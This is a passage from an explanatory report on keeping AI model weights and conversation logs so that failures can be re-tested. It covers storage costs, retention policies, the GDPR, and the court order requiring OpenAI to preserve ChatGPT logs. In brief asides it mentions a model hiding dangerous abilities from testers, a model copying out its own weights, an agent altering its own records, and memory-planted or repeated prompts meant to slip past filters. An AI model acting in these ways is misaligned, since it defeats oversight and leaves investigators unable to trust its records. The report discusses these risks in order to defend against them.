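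The promise also doesn't give anyone outside Anthropic a right to run an archived model. An injured user or a regulator would need the company to grant access, run the tests itself or comply with a legal order. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz suggested having a trusted third party run the old models, which would reduce this dependence.

The commitment does not cover what happens if Anthropic closes. Mowshowitz proposes that the company arrange for others to take over the weights if it fails before they are safe to release. A buyer of the failed company would probably keep valuable weights, but it would not have made the commitment itself and might see no reason to pay to store a retired model. A merger would raise the question of whether the company's "lifetime" had ended.

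Anthropic could also abandon its pledge to preserve model weights. The Decoder reported that the company repeated the pledge in Claude's constitution, the document describing how its models should think and behave. In it, Anthropic cites "the fact that model weights aren't deleted" as something to tell Claude about its situation. Breaking the pledge would therefore be embarrassing, but a public statement of intent is much weaker protection than a contract with an outside archive.

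### What it costs to store and run an old model

Storing weights costs very little. Take a model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes:

$$10^{12}\times 2\ \text{bytes}=2\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}=2\ \text{TB}$$

An ordinary hard drive can hold a model's weights. Meditations on Digital Minds asked three AI models to estimate the cost of storing Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights, and each put it below $100 a year. Those are rough guesses about a model whose size Anthropic hasn't published. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, three copies in separate places would cost $3,000 a year. At that higher rate, a company that changed its weights every week could store one copy of all 52 versions from a year for $52,000 a year, so cost is a weak reason to keep only the last one.

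Running the model takes far more equipment. *Accelerators*, the chips that do the arithmetic, must hold all the weights in fast memory. With 141 GB on each chip, the capacity of Nvidia's H200, the model needs

$$\left\lceil\frac{2{,}000\ \text{GB}}{141\ \text{GB}}\right\rceil=15\ \text{accelerators}$$

This leaves only 115 GB for the model's working memory, which grows with the number and length of the conversations it is processing. Servers usually hold eight accelerators, so in practice the job would take two servers with 16 accelerators. Storing each weight in one byte would cut the minimum to eight accelerators, but it would also change the system being tested, unless the live service stored its weights the same way.

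A re-test needs those chips only briefly. If an investigator wants 400 replies of 1,000 tokens each, and it takes ten hours to load the model, check it and generate the replies, the re-test uses 160 accelerator-hours. Keeping the same 16 chips ready all year takes 140,160. Even at $10 per accelerator-hour, the re-test would cost $1,600 in computing, compared with $1.4 million for the year. The engineers' time for the re-test could easily cost more than the computing.

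Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Mowshowitz divides this burden into two parts. Engineers have to keep each old model compatible with changing systems, and the company has to either leave a copy running or start one on request, which is slow and expensive. Investigators can wait a day for a model to load, so a re-test avoids most of the second burden. Anthropic's argument is a good reason to end public service, but it hardly applies to an archive that staff open a few times a year.

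Even when the weights are stored, a model gets harder to run as it ages. Serving software depends on particular versions of drivers and of the routines that run on each type of chip. A new chip may need newer versions, which may no longer support an old model's design. Developers can reduce the risk by storing a complete copy of the server software with the weights, and by starting the old system occasionally while people who understand it are still on staff. If engineers have to move a model to new software, they also need saved outputs from the original system for the comparisons described under "Checking whether two systems behave the same".

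Even the settings that users can choose may disappear. In October 2026, Anthropic released a version of its API that rejects any request specifying a temperature. Someone re-testing an app that ran an older Claude model at a temperature of 0.2 would need an earlier version of the API. An agent's tools can also change. In September 2026, Google changed the tools available to its Antigravity coding agent when it works on a user's own computer. The May version edited a file by rewriting all of it, while the new one replaces selected lines. If the May agent had destroyed part of someone's file, an investigator re-testing it with the new tools could get quite a different failure rate.

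### Weights too dangerous to keep

Häggström also argues against preservation itself. Suppose that a model has been in use for some time when its developer discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. The developer's tests before release may have missed this, especially if the model hid its abilities. The company would need to shut the model down quickly, and keeping the weights afterwards might be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them out. In that situation, Häggström says, Anthropic should break its promise. Since the situation is plausible, it should not have made the promise at all. (Häggström's example was a future "Claude Opus 5". Anthropic has since released a model with that name, which is still in service.)

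A reader commenting on the essay suggested that the company move the weights to a maximum-security site with no network connection, let safety researchers study them there for a limited time, and then delete them. This would make remote theft very hard, but an insider could still walk out with a drive, and the site would need enough accelerators to run the model. Meditations on Digital Minds finds Häggström's concern fairly compelling, but answers it by qualifying the promise. A commitment with exceptions for safety is more believable than an absolute one, since few people would expect a company to keep a catastrophic weapon just because it had promised to.

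Deletion may also reduce the danger less than it seems to, because it doesn't recover stolen copies, and a developer that still has its training data and code could build a similar model again. It also permanently removes the best evidence of why the model became dangerous and whether the developer could have found out earlier. That loss may be worth accepting if the danger is severe enough. The developer could first run the model on every reported failure and save the results, but nobody could re-test a failure discovered after the deletion. An exception for safety would also need someone outside the company to approve each deletion, because a developer could use the exception to destroy evidence against itself.

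Most retired models are far less dangerous than that. Still, every stored copy gives thieves another target and could expose trade secrets. An encrypted copy kept offline adds little risk, since the live service already keeps copies on many connected servers. Once a model retires, the developer can remove those copies and keep only the offline one. The risk rises again whenever someone loads the model for a re-test, which is a reason to run re-tests on isolated machines.

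### Openly released weights as an archive

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. Those copies survive the developer's closure or change of policy, and investigators don't need anyone's permission to run the model or study its internals. When Anthropic announced its preservation commitment, some people replied that it should publish its old models. Mowshowitz considers this unreasonable because of the trade secrets involved. Publication is also the only form of preservation that a developer can't undo, so it would be the worst choice for a model that later proved dangerous.

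Published weights don't show what a particular service was running, as Gao and colleagues' audit of Llama endpoints showed. A company that builds a product on an open model may fine-tune it, compress it, and add its own system prompt and filters without publishing any of this. If that product fails, an investigator can start with the downloaded weights, but the company has to supply the rest.

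## What conversation logs contain and how long they are kept

An investigator who has copies of the weights and serving software still needs the input the model had received when it failed. That input is recorded in conversation logs, which companies may delete within weeks.

### Four records of one conversation

"The log" can mean any of four records. The *transcript* is the conversation as the user sees it. The *full input* is the model's whole context, including hidden instructions and stored memory. The *tool record* lists each search, database query or other action and its result. The *operating record* gives the time, model version, route and settings.

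In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on another company's model. A customer asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with "my usual tablets", and the chatbot replies that a few days should be fine. The tablets are warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding when combined with ibuprofen, and the customer ends up in hospital.

| Record | Contents in this case |
|---|---|
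| Transcript | The question and the reply |
| Full input | A system prompt asking for replies under 40 words, a year-old memory note about blood-pressure tablets, an empty list of prescriptions, and the question |
| Tool record | A prescription lookup that timed out and returned the empty list |
| Operating record | 14:05 on 3 June, the model version, a temperature of 0.7, low reasoning effort, and the server that replied |

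Suppose an investigator has only the transcript and sends the question to the right model. The input doesn't identify the usual tablets, so the model responds with a clarifying question, and none of 400 runs produces the dangerous reply. By the rule of three, the failure rate for this input is below 0.75% with 95% confidence. A second investigator sends the full input with the original settings and gets the dangerous reply in 120 of 400 runs, a rate of 30% with a 95% interval from about 26% to 35%. Both calculations are correct, but the first investigator tested a different input from the one the model received in the customer's conversation.

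Even the full input may not show whether a lookup succeeded. An empty prescription list, for example, looks the same whether the customer has no prescriptions or the lookup failed, and only the tool record shows which happened. Investigators also need the tool record to re-test the whole task from the start, because the model may look up something different in a new run and the test has to supply a realistic result.

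Agents need longer records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* includes in them the inputs and outputs of every component, such as filters and the code that assembles prompts, and the state of each tool before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Even so, an agent's browser snapshots may not show whether someone accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, also include every read from and write to the agent's memory, because an attacker can plant instructions there. The record needs a full copy of any data source that the agent can edit, but only a version number for the others.

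Transcripts from ordinary chatbots can also omit information that shaped the responses. Users can personalise a temporary chat in ChatGPT with existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, even though it looks blank at first. Files may also disappear before the conversation about them. In ChatGPT Enterprise, some files that users haven't saved separately expire after 48 hours, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

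### Retention periods

A *retention period* is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it. ChatGPT keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. Claude and Grok do the same, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and xAI (2025). Gemini deletes chats after 18 months by default, but users can change this setting (Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*). Developer services mostly delete records on a schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic (*How long do you store my organization’s data?*) usually do so after 30 days, and Google's Gemini API (*Additional usage policies*) usually does so after 55 days.

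According to *Data Retention Policy*, a summary by the terms-tracking website ConductAtlas, Meta's privacy policy sets no fixed maximum retention period. For Meta's Llama API, ConductAtlas (2026) lists three grounds for keeping content: legal compliance, Meta's rights under the agreement, and flagged violations.

Companies revise their retention periods, so each one needs a date. In September 2025, Google stored flagged prompts from cloud customers for up to 30 days, and by November 2026 it had raised the limit to 90 days. Anthropic kept feedback for ten years under its 2024 policy and now keeps it for five.

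| Service | Ordinary conversations | Deleted, temporary or private chats | Flagged, reviewed or training copies | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for individuals | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it; de-identified copies may remain | 18 November 2026 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for organisations | Until the user or the workspace's policy deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it | 18 November 2026 |
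| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store data until the developer deletes it | Not applicable | Longer if necessary to prevent harm; no training unless the customer opts in | 6 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude for individuals | Until the user deletes them | Deleted chats up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years; training copies up to 5 years | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude for organisations | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years; feedback 5 years | June 2026 |
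| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Not applicable | Flagged content up to 2 years | June 2026 |
| Google, Gemini app | 18 months by default | Temporary chats 72 hours | Human-reviewed chats up to 3 years | 5 May 2026 |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | Not applicable | No training on abuse logs | May 2026 |
| Google, cloud service | No abuse log for most Google models unless a filter flags the prompt | Not applicable | Flagged prompts up to 90 days | 23 November 2026 |
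| ConductAtlas on Meta's privacy policy | No fixed maximum | No special rule in the summary | No fixed maximum | Undated |
| Meta, business chats using its AI | Under Meta's privacy policy | Not applicable | Meta may use messages to improve its AI | 30 July 2025 |
| ConductAtlas on Meta's Llama API | On the three grounds above | Not applicable | A policy flag is one of the grounds | 29 May 2026 |
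| xAI, Grok for individuals | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer for safety, security or legal reasons; de-identified copies may remain | 12 May 2025 |

The xAI entry is the oldest dated one, but a copy of the company's privacy policy that ConductAtlas stored in August 2026 has the same 30-day limit for deleted chats. OpenAI's undated app listing on Slack gives a minimum retention period of 90 days for ChatGPT workspaces. Courts can override any of these periods, as one did when it ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs.

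A long retention period doesn't always help the person who was harmed. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so a reviewed chat may exist for three years without anyone being able to find it by the user's name. Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. After two years, an investigator might learn that a filter had flagged the chat but be unable to read it.

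Users may also delete conversations they feel ashamed of, and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore a deleted chat. A family that learns of the harm later may find no record of the conversation in the account.

### Zero retention

Some business customers want a *zero-retention* contract, under which the developer doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as an option for eligible API customers, many of whom handle health records, financial data or confidential plans.

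Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and features designed to store conversations or files still store them. Google's customers have to turn off several features to get zero data retention, and some logs can't be turned off. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that when a model uses Google Search, Google keeps the search queries for up to three days. Google doesn't link the queries to a customer, so they would hardly help an investigator. When a model uses Google Maps, Google keeps the prompts, any added context and the output for 30 days. These logs contain more of what a re-test needs, but Google says it may use them only to keep the service reliable, for example in debugging.

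Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for safety monitoring of its most capable models, including Fable 5, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works, and a filter that examines one request at a time can miss the pattern.

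In August, OpenAI previewed a different solution, in which the customer stores the content on its own servers, automated systems search it for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of each alert. The records needed for a re-test would still exist, but an investigator would have to get them from the customer. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models if it needs to investigate severe risks.

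Privacy promises can also lead companies to delete data suddenly. In July 2026, a researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from SpaceXAI, was uploading customers' entire code repositories. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test the assistant sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI said that it never retained code from zero-retention customers, and Elon Musk promised to delete all user data uploaded up to then. Customers had good reason to want this, but if the assistant had earlier damaged someone's code, the deletion could have removed the company's copy of what the assistant was working on.

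Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announces Incognito Chat, a consumer product that runs in a protected environment that Meta says it cannot read. Meta doesn't save the conversations, and by default the user's own copy disappears too. MacRumors (2026) points out that lawsuits against OpenAI have used chat logs recovered by the plaintiffs, and that there would be far less evidence without those logs. A user could take screenshots, but these would preserve only the transcript.

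### Who holds which record

In the pharmacy case, the pharmacy is the *deployer*, the company that built a product on someone else's model. Its software assembled the system prompt, the memory note and the prescription lookup result, then sent the whole request to the developer. The pharmacy knows who the customer is and can check whether its database failed that afternoon. But it may have saved only the question and the reply, because that is all its customer-service staff normally look at.

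The developer received the full input and knows which server replied. It may also hold reasoning that it didn't send back, but it doesn't know that the lookup timed out or that anyone went to hospital. If the developer deletes the request after 30 days and the pharmacy never saved a copy, the full input is lost, even though both companies followed their own policies.

Other companies may hold other parts of the record. If the pharmacy uses Amazon's or Google's cloud to access a Claude model that requires data retention, the cloud company keeps the retained data. Google's customers must also agree to share that data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google Cloud can save requests and responses to the deployer's own database, but this feature is off by default. When an OpenAI model uses a tool run by another company, that company's retention policy covers the data sent to the tool. Some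 evidence, such as browser settings or the versions of installed software, exists only on the user's computer.

Even if all the parts survive, someone has to match them up. People who report a problem in ChatGPT can include a conversation ID, which OpenAI can use to find the logs. A deployer needs a similar identifier for each request, saved by both the deployer and the model provider. Matching by time is less reliable because, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, different systems' clocks may show different times. An agent's records are weaker evidence if the agent can alter them, so it helps to store a copy where the agent cannot reach it.

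### The chance that a log survives

Whether a log still exists when someone asks for it depends on how long the harm takes to surface. Let $T$ be the number of days between the conversation and the discovery of harm, and suppose that $T$ follows an exponential distribution with an average of 90 days. This means that most harms surface fairly soon, while a few take much longer. If the company deletes the log after $R$ days, the chance that the harm surfaces first is

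$$P(T\le R)=1-e^{-R/90}$$

This is $1-e^{-1/3}$, or 28%, for a 30-day log and $1-e^{-2}$, or 86%, for a 180-day log. After discovery, someone still has to work out that a chatbot was involved, find the right company and get it to stop the deletion. If that takes $d$ days, $R-d$ replaces $R$ in the formula, and the log cannot be saved when $d$ exceeds $R$.

| Retention period | Example | Log survives if the request is immediate | Log survives if the request takes 14 days |
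|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Temporary chat in the Gemini app | 3% | 0% |
| 30 days | Anthropic's API | 28% | 16% |
| 55 days | Gemini API | 46% | 37% |
| 180 days | Invented policy | 86% | 84% |
| 18 months | Saved chat in the Gemini app | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A two-week delay cuts the 30-day log's chance of survival by more than 40% but hardly affects the 180-day log's. With no delay, the company would have to keep the log for about 270 days ($90\ln 20$) to give it a 95% chance of survival.

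When a re-test needs records from two companies, the shorter retention period limits how often both are available. Suppose the pharmacy keeps its tool record for 180 days, long enough for 86% of cases, and the developer keeps the full input for 30 days, long enough for 28%. Both records survive in 28% of cases, not the 24% that multiplying the two rates would give, because both depend on the same discovery date. Keeping the tool record longer, even for ten years, would not improve the chance of having both, so the pharmacy would do better to save the full input itself.

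These percentages depend heavily on the exponential assumption. If every harm took exactly 90 days to surface, all of the 180-day logs but none of the 30-day logs would still exist by then. The man with bromide poisoning had been taking sodium bromide for three months before he reached hospital. A log of the original advice kept for 30 or 55 days would have been gone by that point, though a chat saved in his account could have lasted. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months, the minimum retention period for some logs under EU law, may be too short to catch an attack that someone planted in an agent gradually.

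### Why surviving logs overstate failures

Companies keep some conversations longer because a safety filter flagged them, a user complained, or a reviewer examined them. If this makes failures more likely to survive than ordinary conversations, anyone who estimates the failure rate from an old archive will get too high a figure.

Let $p$ be the share of all conversations that contain a failure, $s_1$ the chance that a failed conversation survives, and $s_0$ the chance that any other conversation does. The share of failures among the surviving logs is

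$$\frac{p\,s_1}{p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0}$$

Suppose a service has a million conversations, and 1% of them contain a failure. After the ordinary logs expire, 20% of the failures and 1% of the other conversations remain. The archive then holds 2,000 failures among 11,900 conversations, which suggests a failure rate of about 17% instead of the true 1%. A bigger archive chosen in the same way would be just as misleading.

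If the company knows both survival rates, it can correct the count by dividing each group by its own rate. Dividing 2,000 by 0.20 gives 10,000 failures, and dividing 9,900 by 0.01 gives 990,000 other conversations, giving the correct failure rate of 1%. But the company may not know how many failures it deleted. It can avoid this problem by keeping a random sample of all conversations, whether or not they were flagged. For one of its developer services, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review under some customers' settings. That sample would support an estimate of the overall rate only if OpenAI picked it at random, and its description does not specify whether it does.

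The size of the error also varies with the type of failure. Filters that look for policy violations are good at catching requests for weapons, but the pharmacy chatbot's reply about ibuprofen violates no usage policy and looks like ordinary helpful advice. It would probably be kept only if the customer complained. An archive of flagged chats could therefore greatly overrepresent one kind of failure and contain hardly any examples of another.

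None of this biases a re-test of a single saved context. The investigator generates new replies from the same context, so it doesn't matter why the context survived, provided the original failure isn't counted among the new runs. If the pharmacy chatbot fails in 120 of 400 runs, 30% is a sound estimate of its failure rate for that conversation, whether a filter saved it, a customer reported it or the company kept everything.

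The bias returns when someone treats that 30% as typical. Suppose customers ask two questions 1,000 times each, and the chatbot fails 30% of the time on the first and 0.1% on the second. That produces about 300 failures on the first question and one on the second. An investigator who picks a failure at random will almost certainly pick one from the first question, and re-testing that question will correctly give 30%. But the failure rate across both questions is only about 15%, and it could be far lower across everything customers ask.

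## Privacy limits on keeping conversations

Privacy is the main reason for a company not to keep every conversation for years, even though doing so would ensure that logs exist when investigators need them. In 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations, and a dispute followed over whether privacy outweighed the demand for evidence.

### The case for deleting conversations

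The argument for privacy limits is that people tell chatbots intimate things and rely on being able to delete those conversations, and that thieves can steal stored conversations, companies can sell them and courts can demand them. Another premise is that hardly any of these conversations will ever be evidence.

In its objection to the court's order, OpenAI (2025) described people using ChatGPT to learn about a relative's illness, draw up household budgets and write wedding vows. The company had an interest in stressing how personal chats are, but the failures that people investigate confirm that they can be this personal. For example, someone might later want to erase the message about hunger pangs that ChatGPT praised in April 2025. Chats also describe relatives, patients and colleagues, who had no say in whether a company should keep the conversations.

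OpenAI also argued that people use ChatGPT more freely because they can delete a chat or open a temporary one, and the company then deletes the text within 30 days. That promise has always had limits, since OpenAI's policy makes an exception for records it is legally required to keep. Users could reasonably expect OpenAI to delete their chats in ordinary circumstances, but not if a court ordered it to keep them.

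The longer a service keeps conversations, the more of them a thief could copy in a single break-in. At a constant daily volume, extending retention from 30 days to two years multiplies the number at risk by about 24. Moving older conversations offline makes theft harder but does not prevent a sale or a court order.

OpenAI said the publishers suing it had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept had no bearing on their claims. That leaves up to six conversations in 100,000. In an archive of ten billion, that could be 600,000 conversations, which is still a lot of evidence, and nobody can tell in advance which conversations those will be.

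These premises make a good case for deleting most conversations soon. They hardly apply to a conversation that someone has already reported as harmful, because it is likely to be evidence and the injured user usually wants the company to keep it. Deciding whether to keep a conversation is harder when nobody has complained about it yet.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts much of this argument into law. It applies to *personal data*, meaning any information about an identifiable person, which includes nearly every chat tied to an account.

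Under *purpose limitation*, a company may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. A company that wants to re-test failures should therefore name safety investigations as a purpose from the start. Under *storage limitation*, it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The regulation sets no fixed period, so the company must choose one and justify it. The mere possibility of a future lawsuit is a poor justification, because it would support keeping everything forever.

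The *right to erasure* lets people demand that a company delete their data without undue delay, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The company may still keep what it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, or to comply with a duty under EU or member-state law. An American court order does not create a duty under EU law, so a company that receives such an order would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims and show that it needed the data. It could show this much more easily for one customer's chat after an injury than for every deleted chat in Europe.

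Article 18 of the GDPR helps the injured person more directly. If they need their personal data for a legal claim and the company no longer needs it, they can require the company to keep it and do almost nothing else with it. In the invented pharmacy case, the customer who bled after taking ibuprofen could use this right to stop the pharmacy deleting the chat, if the request arrived in time. The right covers only the customer's personal data, which probably doesn't include the system prompt and certainly doesn't include the model weights.

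### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers brought similar cases, which the courts grouped in New York. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs partly to find out how often it reproduced their work. This frequency is a kind of failure rate across all users' conversations, whereas a re-test measures the failure rate in one context.

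In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve all user conversations. The publishers raised the matter again on 12 May, accusing OpenAI of destroying data. The next day, before OpenAI had replied, Wang issued a preservation order telling it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Three days later she declined to reconsider, explaining that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete their chats. If they were, the surviving logs would understate the copying.

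OpenAI disputed that theory in its objection of 3 June. It said the publishers had produced no evidence that users deleted conversations to hide what they had done, and had conceded that articles were hard to extract from ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that it already held tens of billions of conversations that users hadn't deleted, more than enough for a sample, and that full compliance would take months of engineering. It also said it had told the Times about its deletion practices in February 2024 and heard no objection for ten months.

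OpenAI's argument about the API, which the order also covered, is hard to answer. Developers cannot choose individual API logs to delete, and all of them are deleted after 30 days, so ChatGPT users' choices about which chats to delete cannot bias the API logs. The argument that the surviving chats were sufficient is weaker because it assumes that they resemble the deleted ones, which nobody can check without keeping some deleted chats.

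Checking whether deleted chats are more likely to be relevant does not require keeping all of them. If six in 100,000 conversations are relevant, random samples of a million deleted and a million undeleted chats would each contain about 60 relevant ones. If deleted chats were twice as likely to be relevant, their sample would contain about 120, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. On 27 May, Wang told the two sides to work on a similar comparison, which OpenAI had proposed, but left the full order in force in the meantime.

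Users had almost no say in the order. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, Jason Bramble, president of Spark Innovations, asked on 16 May to join the case only to oppose the order. OpenAI's objection cites a complaint of "overreaching into the private affairs of third parties" from a motion to intervene, apparently Bramble's. The court denied the motion on procedural grounds, so it did not settle whether users have a privacy right that could defeat such an order.

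Even this broad order left gaps for an investigator. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI said it was preserving text prompts and outputs, which covers the transcript but not necessarily stored memories, hidden instructions or how each request was routed. According to the publishers, OpenAI told them in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. An investigator who opened those logs years later might not be able to tell which field held the model version.

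OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, said the company would still store some user data from April to September 2025 because the Times continued to demand it. The data starts in April, presumably because chats that users had deleted in the 30 days before the order still existed. Only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

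OpenAI no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Asked whether the original order had broken the GDPR, Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said only that the company had to follow the law and that the demand didn't meet its privacy standards. Two people who deleted the same kind of chat in June 2025, one in Boston and one in Berlin, may therefore have quite different chances of finding it again.

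### Twenty million chats

The next dispute was over who could read the logs that OpenAI had kept anyway. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, then resisted handing over all of those. On 12 November 2025, the News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in court, wrote that the privacy concern was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. In a letter two days later, OpenAI (2025) said it had proposed to find the relevant chats itself by *n-gram matching*, which searches for runs of words that also appear in the publishers' articles.

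Matching would have exposed far fewer people's chats. But it finds only what the searcher thought to look for, and a close paraphrase of an article might share no long run of words with the original. Matching would also have left OpenAI to search for evidence against itself. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats with identifying details removed. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) complained that she had called users' privacy concerns sincere and then minimised them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

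The publishers quote Stein as reasoning that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. This answers the objection for chats that users chose to leave in their accounts, but it is less convincing for deleted chats, which the company would have kept only because a court ordered it to.

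OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December with more than 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool. Wang said this was over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Later logs would have shown how often ChatGPT reproduced articles with the filter in place.

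OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company complied with the order and that its access controls are meant to stop the Times copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant. It adds that the Times and Wang both relied on Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million conversations in another case, and argues that this set no precedent.

### The sanctions motion

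Lidgett (2026) reported in January, in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*, that the publishers had accused OpenAI of failing to maintain its logs. In March, Wang put off a decision on sanctions. On 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a much longer motion. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20-million sample, to treat it as established that the logs show substantial copying, to tell the jury so, and to make OpenAI pay some of their costs. The right-hand column below gives the court's remarks as quoted in the motion.

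| Subject | What the publishers allege | What the court has said |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion after the order | OpenAI took no steps to comply and let more than a million chats chosen for the sample disappear | In February 2026, "how and whether" OpenAI had complied was still an "ongoing issue" |
| Replacement chats | OpenAI's substitutes make up about 10% of the sample and leave too few chats in which ChatGPT looked up web pages | No reported finding |
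| Ability to search | OpenAI hid its search tools and a set of 78 million chats from which it had already removed personal details | No reported finding |
| Redactions | OpenAI over-redacted the sample to obstruct the case | The redacted data was "unusable" |
| Testimony | OpenAI obstructed the questioning of its witness | OpenAI's objections "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning |

The publishers and OpenAI disagree about what OpenAI did after the order. In June 2025, OpenAI told the court that it had taken every step immediately available and was preserving text prompts and outputs. The publishers rely on April 2026 testimony from OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, but the public copy of their motion redacts most of it, so outsiders have only the publishers' paraphrase. The publishers also attribute 731,402 of the replacements to a processing error and elsewhere in the motion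 call this group 5% of the sample, but it is 3.7% of 20 million.

The motion also groups deletion with compression. It says that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs, which made them unsearchable, and destroyed billions more. Compressed logs are slow and expensive to retrieve, but an investigator who needs one known conversation can still recover it, which is impossible once the log is deleted.

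OpenAI denies all of this. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the allegations "blatantly false" and an effort to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI filed its formal answer in mid-August. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), it said the publishers want an "end run around proving their case" and defended the millions of dollars it spent on producing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that the company argued the publishers had mischaracterised events and built their motion on routine practices in large cases.

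There is no sign yet of a ruling. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, described the main copyright question as still undecided on 2 November. A 25 November copy of OpenAI's own list of developments includes court orders from August and October but none on sanctions. OpenAI might have left out an unfavourable order, but the press would probably have reported one this important.

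How much the missing chats matter depends on how much they differed from the rest. Suppose that 5% of the sampled chats are missing and that 0.1% of the remaining ones reproduce an article. The share in the original sample was 0.095% if none of the missing chats reproduced an article, and about 5.1%, more than fifty times as high, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If the missing chats were three times as likely as the others to reproduce an article, the share was 0.11%, close to the 0.1% in the remaining chats. Neither the publishers nor OpenAI can show which figure is right, because the missing chats no longer exist. Copying the sample to separate storage on the day it was chosen would have avoided the problem.

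### When engineers can't look

Privacy controls also make these systems harder for engineers to repair. In its account of the three serving bugs of 2025, Anthropic wrote that its controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations with Claude, particularly those not submitted as feedback. The controls kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

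Privacy was only part of the reason for the delay. Anthropic also blamed noisy tests, symptoms that differed between platforms, and Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes, which masked the damage in evaluations. The company did not estimate how much sooner engineers would have found the faults with unrestricted access to conversations.

The obstacle Anthropic described was a limit on who could read conversations, whether or not the company had stored them. A company can keep records that its staff can't casually open, and most compromises between privacy and investigation use this approach.

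### Holding reported conversations

The simplest compromise is to delete conversations on the normal schedule unless someone reports a problem, and in that case to keep everything a re-test would need. A hypothetical service with a million conversations a day would store 30 million at any time if it kept each one for 30 days. If people reported 200 a day and the company kept each of those for two years, it would store another 146,000, an increase of less than 0.5%.

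A hold of this kind should be easy to trigger, because a relative or a doctor may learn of the harm before the user does. Freezing a record reveals nothing to the person who asked for it, and the company can wait for proof of identity or a court order before letting anyone read the record. A false report then uses only a little storage space. The hold should also cover the model version and configuration.

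The weakness of this approach is that a hold can't recover a log that expired before anyone reported the harm. A longer normal retention period would save more of those logs, but it would have the privacy drawbacks already described.

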